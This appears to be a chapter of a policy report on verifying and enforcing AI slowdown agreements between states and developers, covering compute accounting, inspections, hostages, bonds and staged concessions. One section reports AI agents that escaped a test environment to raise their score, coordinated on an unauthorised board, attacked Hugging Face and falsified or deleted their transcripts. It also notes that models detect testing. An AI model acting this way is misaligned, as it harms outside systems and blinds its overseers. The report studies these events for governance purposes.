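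Scher and Thiergart call the general approach compute accounting. A data centre's operator has to show that too little chip time is unaccounted for to carry out a violation, but doesn't have to prove what every chip did at every moment. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can confirm how 95% of them were used, 360,000 remain unaccounted for. A forbidden training run that needs a million chip-hours would not fit into one month's unaccounted-for time, but it would fit into three months', so inspectors have to add up the gaps over time and across sites. If better algorithms cut the requirement to 300,000 chip-hours, a single month would be enough.

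These tools are not ready for use between rival states. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified, but they think a determined state could probably get around the chip-based and add-on systems until research has advanced substantially. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one kind of secure guard processor that attaches to existing chips in under two years, but that most of the methods they reviewed would take years of research. Re-running work also requires machines that both sides trust, which they say would be hard to achieve. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* (2026) proposes controlling the movement of information instead of relying on mutually trusted chips.

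Harack and colleagues judged what states could verify in 2025 and what they might verify after five years of serious effort.

| Agreement | In 2025 | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Share AI chips or knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the giver can tolerate possible misuse | The same |
| Pool resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
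| Regulate computations in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The fourth row matters most for a slowdown. To change its answer from "no" to "yes", the parties would have to install purpose-built equipment in data centres and create at least one data centre that both sides had verified. Harack and colleagues expect this to require major investment.

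Small-scale work on such equipment has begun. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026), the engineering firm Amodo describes its pilot, which uses network taps and recomputation on one rack of Nvidia chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes the results, including the failures. Both companies have an interest in the success of the systems they build, so the published failures should be more informative than the companies' optimism.

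Scher and Thiergart think that states could probably verify many AI agreements even if they had to do so very soon. They argue that access can often substitute for technology, since letting inspectors into data centres reduces the need for specialised equipment. But Harack and colleagues assume that the same data centres may handle military and intelligence work, in which case a government would be unlikely to give foreign inspectors free access.

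### Inspectors, insiders and spies

On-site inspection has well-established precedents. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, notes that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Auditors could similarly work inside AI companies, as embedded evaluators already do at some companies by invitation. They could read records, watch projects develop and compare what staff do with what managers declare. But they can inspect only the places they know about. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand short-notice inspections of suspicious sites in any member state, but no member has ever done so.

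Whistleblowers can reveal a project that no inspector knows to look for. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes simple enough to set up now, but are unsure how well they would work, because that depends on how many people know about the project and how loyal those people are. Suppose each person who knows has a 0.5% chance of reporting the project in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them reports it within the year is then 92% if 500 people know and 10% if 20 people know.

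Scher suggests cash rewards and asylum for whistleblowers' families. As a precedent, he cites the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Inspectors could also interview researchers. Scher roughly estimates that tens of thousands of people have skills relevant to the most advanced AI work, a small enough group to question. But interviews fail if people lie well, and scientists have not established that lie detectors are a reliable screening tool. Automation will weaken both methods, since fewer people who might talk are needed when AI systems do most of a project's research.

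National intelligence agencies can use intercepted communications, informants, financial records and satellite images without a rival's permission. Harack and colleagues think such methods can show a rival's activities in general terms, such as its investment in chips and power, but reveal little about particular computations. An agency may also be unable to convince others of its findings, because sharing the evidence may expose its source.

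American intelligence on Iraq was wrong in both directions. Agencies underestimated the country's nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War. By 2002 they had concluded that Iraq was still pursuing weapons of mass destruction, although it had suspended its programmes by 1996. According to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019), this conclusion rested almost entirely on presumption. Iraq had hidden weapons programmes before, so a lack of evidence was not reassuring.

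### The transparency dilemma

Full access would have settled the question in Iraq, but Coe and Vaynman explain why even a government that intends to comply might refuse it. In their model, one state could secretly arm while another watches it. The first state can stay closed, leaving the other to rely on its own spies and satellites, or it can open up. Opening up makes cheating easier to catch, but it may also expose weaknesses that the other state could exploit in a war or an arms race.

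A deal therefore needs enough openness to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side does better by breaking the deal and using what it has learned. Suppose openness equals the chance of catching a cheat in time. In the earlier game, the inspected developer complies if openness is above one third. Suppose also that a rival that breaks the deal to exploit secrets learned from inspections gets 1, the value of an ordinary race, plus 4 times the level of openness. Keeping the deal gives the rival 3, so it complies as long as openness is below one half. Any level between one third and one half works. But if the secrets are twice as valuable, the rival breaks the deal once openness exceeds one quarter, and no level works for both.

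The inspecting side cannot credibly promise not to exploit what it sees, which is another commitment problem. Coe and Vaynman find that without this problem, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because each side could inspect as much as it needed to. They treat the expense of inspection as negligible compared with the cost of an arms race.

In the 1990s Iraq mostly obstructed inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and of the office that hid its weapons programmes, which also ran Saddam's personal security. The United States was trying to organise his overthrow, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials saw the obstruction as evidence that Iraq was hiding weapons. Coe and Vaynman argue that the 2003 war would not have happened if inspections had not also threatened the regime. Nobody can test that, but their account explains why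 a government with no forbidden weapons would behave as if it had them.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 shows how negotiators can ease the dilemma. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it did not want Soviet inspectors to have such access to its own plants. One Soviet factory was particularly hard to monitor because it made both the banned SS-20 missile and the permitted SS-25, which looked much the same from the outside. American engineers devised an X-ray sensor for the factory's exit that measured part of each missile inside its container. Coe and Vaynman recount that the sensor could distinguish the two without revealing anything else about the permitted missile.

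AI presents a hard version of the same problem. Coe and Vaynman expect the dilemma to be worse when the restricted activity is small, quick or similar to civilian work, and when other secrets are kept in the same place. A single data centre might serve ordinary customers, train a company's next model and process military intelligence. Vaynman and Volpe note in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that states also want to keep the civilian benefits of a technology whose military uses they might agree to restrict.

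Cryptography may serve the same purpose as the factory sensor. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, outlines how one party could run an agreed program on its private data and show the other only the result, with proof that it used the right program and data. Dong Ting of Tsinghua University in Beijing makes a similar case in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (2026). The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says some recent Nvidia chips can already do this on a limited scale for low-sensitivity work. For the most sensitive work, states would first have to invest heavily in secure data centres.

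Proof that a developer ran an agreed safety test does not show that the test works. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says that INF Treaty checks compared physical measurements with objective standards, and that there is no comparable way to tell in advance whether an AI system will cause harm. Rules about how much computing power a developer uses avoid this problem, though computing power is only a rough guide to the danger.

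### Agreements tend to cover what the parties can see

Past rivals often dealt with the dilemma by limiting only what they could already observe. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. It left out underground tests because seismic instruments could not always distinguish them from earthquakes and the two sides could not agree on inspections. The United States wanted more inspections than the Soviet Union, which regarded compulsory inspections as a cover for espionage.

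In 1964 the United States proposed freezing both sides' numbers of missiles and bombers, with inspectors to check. The Soviet Union refused to admit inspectors, and American officials privately had doubts about letting Soviet inspectors into their own facilities. By the time the two countries signed the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) agreements in 1972, spy satellites could see missile silos and submarines but could not reliably observe the missiles themselves, so the negotiators limited launchers instead.

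Coe and Vaynman find the same pattern in the 1920s and 1930s. The great powers limited large warships, which took years to build in open shipyards, but reached no agreement on armies or air forces. The naval treaties held down spending on big ships for more than a decade, while the powers kept arming in other ways. An AI agreement that covered only large data centres could likewise push competition into research that needs fewer chips.

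### Could anyone see recursive self-improvement?

A limit on recursive self-improvement would be much harder to check than a limit on large data centres, because AI systems can suggest ideas, write code and test the results on a small number of chips. Scher cites a study which found that about half of the new methods behind two leading 2024 models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips to develop. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

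Some of the most important research is easier for rivals to detect because developers have to test it on many more chips. Ideas that work in small experiments often fail in large models, and some of the most consequential ones have different effects at different scales. Nobody outside the leading companies knows how much a lack of computing power limits their research. If it limits them severely, a secret project would either progress slowly or grow large enough to risk detection.

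Amodo says its tools might verify, for example, that certain chips are only running existing models and not training new ones. This would not rule out self-improvement, because an existing model could be doing research on how to build its successor. Inspectors would also have to know what the model was working on, or at least be sure that it was incapable of such research. AI companies already use automated filters to look for prohibited uses of their models. Scher thinks they could fairly easily add AI research to the list, but that it would be much harder to prove to an outsider that the filters cover every relevant chip.

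Scher lists 28 measures that could help verify limits on AI research or make violations less likely, including code reviews, search warrants and undercover operations. He considers it especially valuable to examine large training runs for methods that nobody had used before the agreement. A secret project might still discover such a method, but it would risk exposure by using it on monitored machines. Inspectors could also test new models for unexplained gains in ability, but they would need access to the models, and models are increasingly able to detect when they are being tested.

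For now, nobody could verify a complete ban on recursive self-improvement. An agreement could more realistically cover its large-scale uses, as the nuclear test ban covered explosions that everyone could detect. That would not be enough if secret small-scale research could produce a decisive lead without a large training run, because monitoring the biggest data centres would miss it. Scher regards secret data centres as the most difficult problem for this reason, especially once AI systems can do the research without human experts.

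### Can the United States verify China's promises?

In September 2026 David Sacks, a leading AI adviser to President Trump, said on Fox News that "we don't have trust and we can't verify". The Associated Press reported the remark in *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026), shortly before a planned meeting between Trump and China's leader Xi Jinping. Sacks contrasted AI with nuclear weapons in the Cold War and argued that it would be impossible to verify whether China was honouring any AI commitment.

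Two months later, Chinese, American and other researchers took a more hopeful view in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026), a paper from the Safe AI Forum. Shih, Song and colleagues argue that verification could create more room for the two countries to cooperate. They discuss three complementary approaches, which rely on oversight, proof and infrastructure. They acknowledge that the methods vary in maturity and that finding arrangements both countries can accept will take more research and testing.

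Sacks is largely right that detailed rules for what happens inside data centres cannot be verified, and Harack and colleagues also considered them unverifiable in 2025. But his claim is too broad, because satellites can already find most large data centres that nobody is trying to hide, and inspectors could start counting chips as soon as both governments let them in. When he contrasts AI with the Cold War, he also overlooks how little the superpowers could verify when they signed the test ban and the first SALT agreements.

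The disagreement is partly about timing. Shih and colleagues want to prepare for more capable AI systems, while Sacks was arguing about whether to trust China with a slowdown now. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that the United States use its AI talks with China to prepare verification measures. Preparing them would not commit either country to slowing down.

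## When each side holds assets, people or systems the other needs

Inspectors may discover a breach, but discovery alone does not penalize the violator. Rivals with no common court can create the penalty themselves if each leaves something valuable where the other could take it away. In contract theory, a hostage is anything, not only a person, that one party places or leaves in another's power and stands to lose if it breaks its word.

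In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) described hostages as an ancient technique and looked for modern versions. He imagined sending every American five-year-old to kindergarten in the Soviet Union. America would then seem certain not to launch a nuclear attack on the country, though he admitted that the Soviets might not be quite sure of this. He also argued that nuclear deterrence already worked this way. If each side can destroy the other's cities even after being attacked, each holds the other's whole population hostage without moving anyone.

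### How a hostage supports a promise

Suppose a party would gain 6 by cheating on an agreement but has left something it values at 8 with its rival. If it cheats, it loses the 8 and ends up 2 worse off. Its promise to comply is therefore credible even if others distrust it.

A party may have good reason to volunteer for this. *Commitments by Hostage Posting* (Raub, 2009) gives the example of an employer deciding whether to train an employee who might then leave. Say a trained employee gets 4 by staying and 10 by taking the new skills elsewhere. The employer expects to lose its money, so it offers no training and both get nothing. If the employee signs a contract to repay 8 on leaving early, leaving is worth only 2. The employer can then safely pay for the training, and the employee gets 4. An employee can also make leaving expensive without a contract, by buying a house near the job.

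Raub notes that this simple model ignores uncertainty, which matters a great deal when inspectors make mistakes. Suppose they catch 60% of cheats but also wrongly accuse 10% of honest parties. Cheating then raises the chance of losing the hostage by only 50 percentage points, so the hostage must be worth more than 12 to outweigh a gain of 6 from cheating. An honest party would then lose more than 1.2 on average to false accusations, and would refuse any deal worth less to it than that loss. More accurate inspection therefore lets the parties put less at risk.

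The holder also has to judge correctly what the hostage is worth to its giver. Friedman's *The Hostage Problem* describes how King Stephen of England took the young son of a baron, John Marshal, as a guarantee that John would surrender a castle. John used the delay to bring in troops and supplies. When Stephen threatened to kill the boy, John answered that he still had the hammer and anvil to forge more sons. Stephen had overestimated the boy's value to his father, and he could not bring himself to carry out the threat. Schelling saw that the giver faces the same difficulty, since a king who sends his daughter to an enemy court may be unable to prove that he doesn't secretly dislike her.

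### What stops the holder from keeping it

The holder of a hostage can also cheat, by keeping it without cause. Suppose doing so would end a deal whose continuation is worth 4 to the holder. The holder would then return a hostage it values at 1, since keeping it would lose 4 to gain 1, but would keep one it values at 5. In Schelling's example, a robber whose rich victim has no cash on him can take a hostage while he waits for payment, but this works only if he can convincingly promise to return the hostage afterwards.

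The economist Oliver Williamson developed the theory for business contracts in his 1983 article *Credible Commitments*. In *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985), he warned that a holder may keep what it holds without openly stealing it, by provoking a breach or invoking a technicality. He therefore advised a king who cherishes two daughters equally to offer the "ugly" one as a hostage. Losing her would hurt the king just as much, but her captor would be less tempted to keep her.

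A hostage that is worthless to its holder cannot compensate the holder if the giver breaks the deal. Williamson models a manufacturer that can make a part cheaply only if it first buys equipment that has no other use. Suppose the equipment costs 15 and the part then costs 20 to make. By the delivery date, the part is equally likely to be worth any amount from 0 to 100 to the buyer. If the buyer can cancel for free, the manufacturer must charge 50 to break even, because the buyer will cancel half the time at that price.

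Now suppose the buyer agrees to forfeit 15 to the manufacturer if it cancels. The manufacturer can break even at a price of 35, and the buyer cancels only when the part is worth less than the 20 it costs to make. The buyer's average gain rises from 12.5 to 17, after counting the forfeits. But the arrangement works only if the manufacturer receives the full 15. A developer that slowed down relying on a partner's promise would be in a similar position to the manufacturer. Destroying the partner's hostage would punish the partner without restoring the developer's lost time.

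Rivals face an extra difficulty, because whatever hurts one tends to help the other. Suppose the holder gains half of what the giver loses. The hostage must be worth more than 6 to the giver to stop the giver cheating, but less than 8 to stop the holder keeping it, since half of 8 is the 4 that the deal is worth. If the holder gains two-thirds of the giver's loss, the upper limit falls to 6 and no hostage works. Two companies competing for the same customers may therefore find it harder to exchange hostages than a manufacturer and its customer do.

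The parties can set a cash deposit at any size, and it compensates the victim, but Williamson thought cash often wouldn't be enough. The holder may be tempted to contrive a breach, the giver may be unable to check what the holder has invested in the deal, and the parties will haggle over gaps in the contract. One of his alternatives is for both sides to invest in things that are useful only while the relationship lasts. In Schelling's cruder examples, two partners in crime can tear a treasure map in half, or one can carry the gun and the other the ammunition.

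### Why neither side lets go first

Both sides consent to those arrangements, but many real disputes begin when one side seizes something, or stops supplying it, and the other retaliates. *Credible Commitments* distinguishes commitments, which are reciprocal acts to safeguard a relationship, from threats, which are one-sided attempts to gain an advantage. Most seizures are threats in this sense, and they can leave each side holding something it will not return.

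Suppose each of two governments values getting its own property back at 8 and the leverage from holding the other's property at 3.

| | The other side releases | The other side keeps |
|---|---|---|
| A government releases | 8 | 0 |
| A government keeps | 11 | 3 |

Keeping is better whatever the other side does, so both keep and each gets 3 when it could have had 8. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, except that leverage is worth something only if there will be another dispute to use it in. If both governments were certain that a release would end the dispute, the 11 would fall to 8 and the 3 to 0, and even a small drawback to keeping would make release the better choice. Because each side doubts that the dispute is over, it has a reason to keep what it holds, which helps prolong the dispute.

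New seizures make this worse. If a government wins concessions by detaining a foreign executive, it learns that detaining executives works. Even if it arrests one for a genuine crime, the other side may assume it wants a bargaining chip. A government that does not want to encourage more seizures may refuse to trade at all, which harms whoever is already in custody.

Simultaneous release removes the advantage of waiting because it eliminates the outcomes worth 11 and 0, leaving a choice between 8 and 3. It works better for prisoners and physical goods than for a promise to keep supplying something next year.

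Escrow can work when the two sides cannot act at the same time. A third party holds what one or both sides deposit and hands it over once the agreed conditions are met. In January 1981 the United States moved nearly $8 billion of frozen Iranian assets into an escrow account at the Bank of England. The money was to be released once Algeria, the mediator, certified that 52 American hostages had left Iran. Escrow requires a third party that both sides trust and neither can coerce. In an AI agreement, the third party could hold money or the cryptographic keys to a shared facility, but not a stream of future exports.

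Partial release is the most cautious method. In the earlier example, where cheating gains 6 and the hostage is worth 8, the holder can return slightly less than 2 and the promise stays credible. It can return more only if cheating becomes less tempting, perhaps because inspection has improved. Parties can extend this into a stepwise exchange in which each small return depends on the last.

None of these methods prevents a new seizure the following month. To prevent one, each side must still have something to lose after the release.

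### Two technology disputes

In December 2018 Canadian police arrested Meng Wanzhou, chief financial officer of the Chinese technology company Huawei, at Vancouver airport. The United States wanted her extradited on fraud charges over Huawei's business in Iran. Nine days after her arrest, China detained two Canadians, Michael Kovrig and Michael Spavor, and later charged them with espionage. Although the dispute was unrelated to AI safety, it had most of the features that make mutual release difficult.

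Neither side admitted to holding a hostage. Canada said it was following its extradition treaty, and China insisted that the Canadians' cases were unrelated to Meng's. The American position looked less purely legal after President Trump told Reuters that he might intervene in her case if it helped him get a trade deal. Denials like China's make negotiation harder because a government cannot openly promise to return a hostage it denies holding.

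Canada was also holding Meng on behalf of the United States. It could have stopped the extradition, but only American prosecutors could drop the charges. In 2020 the Canadian prime minister, Justin Trudeau, rejected calls to free her in exchange for the two men, arguing that a trade would endanger other Canadians abroad.

In September 2021, Meng reached an agreement with American prosecutors to defer the charges, and she and the two Canadians flew home within hours of one another. The Canadians had spent more than 1,000 days in detention. Meng's release was only partial, because the American charges remained in place until a court dismissed them in December 2022.

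In 2025 a dispute began between the Netherlands and China over Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips used in cars, owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. Nexperia's European factories make the silicon wafers, and its Chinese plant packages most of them into finished chips. At the end of September the Dutch government took powers to block the company's decisions, saying it feared that technology and production would leave Europe. A Dutch court then suspended the Chinese chief executive. China responded by banning exports from the Chinese plant, and carmakers around the world began to run short of parts.

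Nexperia's two halves depended on each other, like the halves of the torn treasure map, but this did not prevent conflict. The Dutch side stopped sending wafers to the Chinese plant in late October, so each half was now withholding what the other needed. China began to allow some exports in November, and the Dutch government suspended its order soon afterwards. China welcomed this only as a first step, because the court's decision was still in force. In February 2026 the court ordered a full investigation and kept the chief executive suspended.

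A government that releases what it holds may do little to settle a dispute when courts and companies control much of what the other side wants. In an AI agreement, for example, a president might promise to restore access to chips, but Congress or a manufacturer could block it.

### Chips and minerals

The United States restricts China's access to the most advanced AI chips, and China dominates the supply of several minerals that American industry needs. In December 2024, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, one day after Washington tightened its chip controls. China suspended the ban a year later as part of a trade truce. NDTV reported in November 2026 that the suspension was due to expire later that month, and that China's commerce ministry was threatening countermeasures against the latest American chip restrictions. The wider truce runs until 10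 January 2027, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

One of those restrictions took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Chinese developers had been renting access abroad to chips they could not legally import.

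In hostage theory, rented chips have an advantage over exported ones because the owner of a foreign data centre can cut off a customer at any time, while the United States cannot easily take back a chip once it is in China. A Chinese developer that relied on rented chips would risk losing access to them if it broke a safety agreement. Threatening to cut off access has no effect on a developer that has already lost it. However, a developer could use rented chips to train a powerful model, which nobody could then take back. American officials who want to slow China's progress may reasonably prefer to deny access now rather than keep the option of denying it later.

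Leverage based on supply also weakens over time. American companies can stockpile minerals and pay for new mines, while China builds its own chips. Suppose a country would lose 8 from a cut-off and gain 6 from cheating, and its dependence falls by a tenth every year. The potential loss drops to 7.2, then 6.5, then 5.8, so after three years it no longer outweighs the gain from cheating. Each cut-off, or threat of one, gives the other side a reason to reduce its dependence faster. Chips and minerals might therefore support an agreement for a few years but not indefinitely.

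For now, both sides have reasons to avoid using all their leverage. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said in NDTV that China should hold off on new rare-earth controls because they would wreck the truce. She thought Trump was China's "best option" within a divided administration. Ng quotes Trump as saying there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". That offers some reassurance, but it also suggests that the restraint depends on two people. Trump has two years left in office, and William Yang, an analyst at the International Crisis Group, expected Democrats in the new Congress to press for stricter chip controls.

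These disputes do not tie chips or minerals to AI safety. To use them as hostages for a safety agreement, the two governments would have to agree in advance which supplies depended on compliance, and keep those supplies out of trade disputes. Otherwise China could not know whether it had lost its chips for breaking the agreement or for raising a tariff, and the threat would do little to encourage compliance.

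### People and access to models

Schelling suggested that enemies might exchange large numbers of their people so that neither would dare to attack. Governments have recently been doing the opposite with AI experts. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities were advising leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States. The authorities reportedly feared that these people would give away secrets, or that the United States would detain them as bargaining chips, as they believed it had done with Meng.

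In 2026 the Financial Times reported that China had stopped two founders of Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, from leaving the country while officials reviewed the company's sale to the American company Meta. The founders' freedom to travel had become tied to a deal that a foreign company wanted. They were not hostages that one country had given to another, however, because China was restricting its own citizens.

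Keeping experts at home protects them from arrest abroad, which removes one source of leverage and one cause of new disputes. It also reduces contact between researchers in rival countries, who might otherwise learn what the others are doing. The moral objection to using people as security for a promise they did not make is overwhelming. Money or computing power can serve as security without putting anyone in custody.

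Access to AI models can become leverage too. Foreigners lost access to Anthropic models in a suspension in June 2026. Whatever its purpose, such a suspension is possible because the models run on computers that their developer controls or rents. A foreign company that has built its business around one of these models could lose a lot if access ends. Models with downloadable weights don't create this dependence, because nobody can recall a copy. A country that fears losing access has good reason to adopt such models or build its own.

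### Developers that need one another

Rival developers also depend on one another for computing power. Anthropic trains and runs its models partly on chips from Google, which owns a share of Anthropic but also makes competing models. OpenAI began renting computing power from Google in 2025. If these companies agreed to slow down, a cloud provider could in principle cut off a customer that cheated.

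Like most things exchanged between rivals, this access is a flawed hostage because the side holding it might gain by withholding it. Google would lose revenue by cutting off a competitor, but it might gain the competitor's customers, so the competitor would worry that Google could find a pretext. The competitor would also have no equivalent hold over Google, which owns its data centres. An agreement could allow the provider to cut off a customer for cheating only if independent assessors had found a breach.

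A small dispute of this kind has already happened. In August 2025 Anthropic cut OpenAI off from its Claude models, saying OpenAI had broken the terms of service. OpenAI said its use of a competitor's models was standard practice. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety evaluations. That exception was sensible, because if a commercial quarrel can stop developers from testing one another's models, they lose a source of safety information when trust between them is low.

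### When one company's agents break into another's systems

On 16 July 2026 the AI platform Hugging Face, where developers share models and data, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company did not know who was responsible and had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. Five days later OpenAI announced that its models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI had been testing the models' ability to exploit software weaknesses, and they escaped the test environment and attacked Hugging Face while trying to get a better score.

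Published accounts give different numbers of agents, partly because they count different things. An independent review by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research found that 1,200 agents communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The law firm Holland & Knight gives the same total and says that "hundreds" took part in the attack. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) refers to thousands of agents on the board, which is hard to reconcile with the review's figure. The review's numbers are better to use because its researchers investigated the incident on OpenAI's premises. The figure of more than 17,000 in Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) is for recorded events in the attack, and the 70,000 in other accounts is for the agents' posts on the board.

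Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. The two companies had no slowdown agreement that the intrusion could have broken. If it had happened between two developers or countries that had promised to leave each other's systems alone, the owner of the agents would say it was an accident. That statement alone would not show that the intrusion was accidental, because an owner that had ordered the attack would say the same thing.

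An early admission is better evidence that an attack was an accident than a late one. Suppose the victim thinks there is a 20% chance that the attack was deliberate. If an innocent owner would come forward within a week 80% of the time, and a guilty one only 10% of the time, a prompt admission lowers that chance to about 3%. But if a guilty owner expected to be identified anyway, it might admit to an "accident" 60% of the time. A prompt admission would then lower the chance only to about 16%. OpenAI came forward when Hugging Face did not know who was responsible, which makes its admission more convincing than one made after the evidence had pointed to OpenAI.

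Records of what the agents did would also help, but the agents' owner usually controls those records. Cybersecurity Dive reports that OpenAI's agents found ways to falsify or delete their own transcripts, so even an honest owner's records might be incomplete. Hugging Face had its own log of the attack, which an investigator could compare with OpenAI's records. Two weeks after the intrusion became public, the companies were still disclosing very different amounts, with an in-depth report from Hugging Face and seven bullet points from OpenAI (Forlini, 2026).

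OpenAI later gave outsiders more access. Researchers from METR and Redwood worked on its premises for six days, according to Axios, and published their own analysis at the end of August. Investigators like these can look for instructions to attack, examine how the test was set up and ask whether the owner benefited from what the agents took, but they cannot rule out an unwritten order. OpenAI also paused some of its training and its work on a new model, as Holland & Knight recounts. A company that had planned the attack would have had less reason to delay its own work this way, though it might have done so to look innocent.

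Governments would find most of this much harder. Few would let a rival's investigators into a laboratory that does military work, and a state that regularly accepted "our AI did it" as an excuse would invite deliberate attacks disguised as accidents. The US or China could give such an explanation quickly through a shared channel for reporting AI incidents, but the other would still need a way to verify it.

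One way around the problem is to make the owner pay regardless of its intentions, so that nobody has to prove them. Suppose a developer would forfeit a bond worth 8 if its agents broke into a rival's systems, and that precautions costing 0.3 would cut the yearly chance of this from 15% to 5%. The precautions would reduce its expected yearly loss by 0.8, which is more than they cost, so it would take them. But a developer that would lose 8 by reporting a break-in, and nothing if the break-in stayed hidden, has a strong reason to conceal it. The agreement would therefore have to take much less from a developer that reports its own accident than from one that conceals it.

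## Who moves first, and how agreements are staged

Bonds and hostages make a promise easier to believe, but one party still has to act first. A developer that slows down this month because its rival has promised to slow down next month takes the risk that the rival won't. Sequencing, or choosing the order in which the parties make their concessions, can reduce this risk. The usual method is to break one large exchange into many small ones.

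### Ten small exchanges instead of one

Suppose two developers have each agreed to make concessions, such as cancelling training runs or opening their records. Each side loses 6 by making its own concessions and gains 10 from the other's, so a completed exchange leaves each 4 better off. If they exchange everything on a single day, a side that cheats gains 10 without losing anything, and it has no later dealings to lose.

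The exchange can be divided into ten equal steps, with both sides acting at the same moment in each. In each step, a side loses 0.6 by making its own concession and gains 1.0 from the other's, so a completed step leaves each side 0.4 better off. A side that cheats avoids the 0.6 loss, but the other side then stops cooperating, so the cheater loses the 0.4 gain from every remaining step.

| Step at which a side cheats | Saved by cheating | Future gains forfeited | Net result |
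|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 3.6 | −3.0 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 2.0 | −1.4 |
| 8 | 0.6 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| 9 | 0.6 | 0.4 | +0.2 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 0 | +0.6 |

A party that cheated at the first step would save 0.6 but give up 3.6. The other party would lose only 0.6 before it could stop, instead of 6.

Dividing an agreement into steps works only if each side can check one step before the next is due. If steps are monthly and detection takes five months, a side that cheats from the start receives five concessions without making any. These are worth 5, more than the 4 it would earn by completing all ten steps honestly. Some concessions also can't be divided. For example, a tenth of a model's trained weights is useless to the recipient.

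### The last step

At step nine, cheating saves 0.6 and forfeits only 0.4, and at step ten it forfeits nothing. If both sides foresee this, each expects the other to cheat at step ten, so neither has anything to protect at step nine, and both cheat there too. The same reasoning applies to step eight and every step before it, so in theory two perfectly calculating parties never start.

People usually do better than this in laboratory versions of the game, often cooperating until the last few rounds. The economists David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson showed in 1982 why this can be rational. If each side sees even a small chance that the other will always return cooperation, both may gain by cooperating until near the end.

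A bond is a more dependable way to keep both sides complying through the last step. Suppose each side deposits 0.65 and forfeits it on any breach. Cheating at step ten now saves 0.6 but loses 0.65, so both sides comply. They then have future cooperation to lose if they cheat at step nine or any earlier step. If the agreement were not divided into steps, the bond would have to exceed 6. The bond holder must keep the money until inspectors have checked the final step. If inspectors would catch only half of breaches at that step, the bond must exceed 1.2.

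If the parties can't arrange a bond, they can make the last steps small. Suppose either side would lose slightly more than 0.1 in reputation by breaking its word. The agreement would then hold through the last step if the first six steps each required a sacrifice of 0.6 and the next four required 0.45, 0.27, 0.16 and 0.1.

Cooperation also works when the relationship has no known end. If the chance of another step is always 60%, a side can expect 1.5 more steps on average, worth 0.6 in total, which is just enough to offset the gain from cheating. A lower chance, such as 50%, isn't enough. This condition is hard to meet in AI, because developers who believe that the first superintelligence will settle the contest expect their dealings to have a last step, even if they don't know when it will come. A pause with a fixed end date also creates a last step, because each side gains by spending the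 final weeks preparing to sprint. The parties could instead agree to end the pause when certain safety conditions are met.

### Moving first without a deal

No AI company wants to slow down first, as Rodriguez (2026) observes in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*. In 1962 the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed graduated reciprocation, a way for one side to move first despite such reluctance. That side announces a series of small concessions, carries each out on schedule and invites the rival to reciprocate without demanding it. Each concession should be easy for the rival to check, and none should weaken the first mover's ability to retaliate. If the rival reciprocates, the concessions grow. If the rival takes advantage, the first mover responds firmly and then tries again.

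In June 1963 President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states also refrained. Less than two months later, the superpowers signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty. The speech may have helped, but the two sides had been negotiating for years and the Cuban missile crisis had recently frightened them both. In August 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev halted all Soviet nuclear tests, but the United States went on testing, and the Soviet Union resumed in 1987.

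In the ten-step example, a side that makes the first concession and gets no reply loses 0.6. If the most it can gain is a single reply worth 1.0, conceding first makes sense only when the chance of a reply is above 60%. If a reply would also lead to nine more steps worth 0.4 each, a 13% chance is enough. A first move can therefore be reasonable even when it will probably fail, provided both sides would carry out the later steps.

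In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) made such a move by committing Anthropic to embedded evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon said his company would follow. In November, Anthropic added a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve the next one. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's voluntary wait is a fraction of what Amodei wants required of everyone, which fits Osgood's approach.

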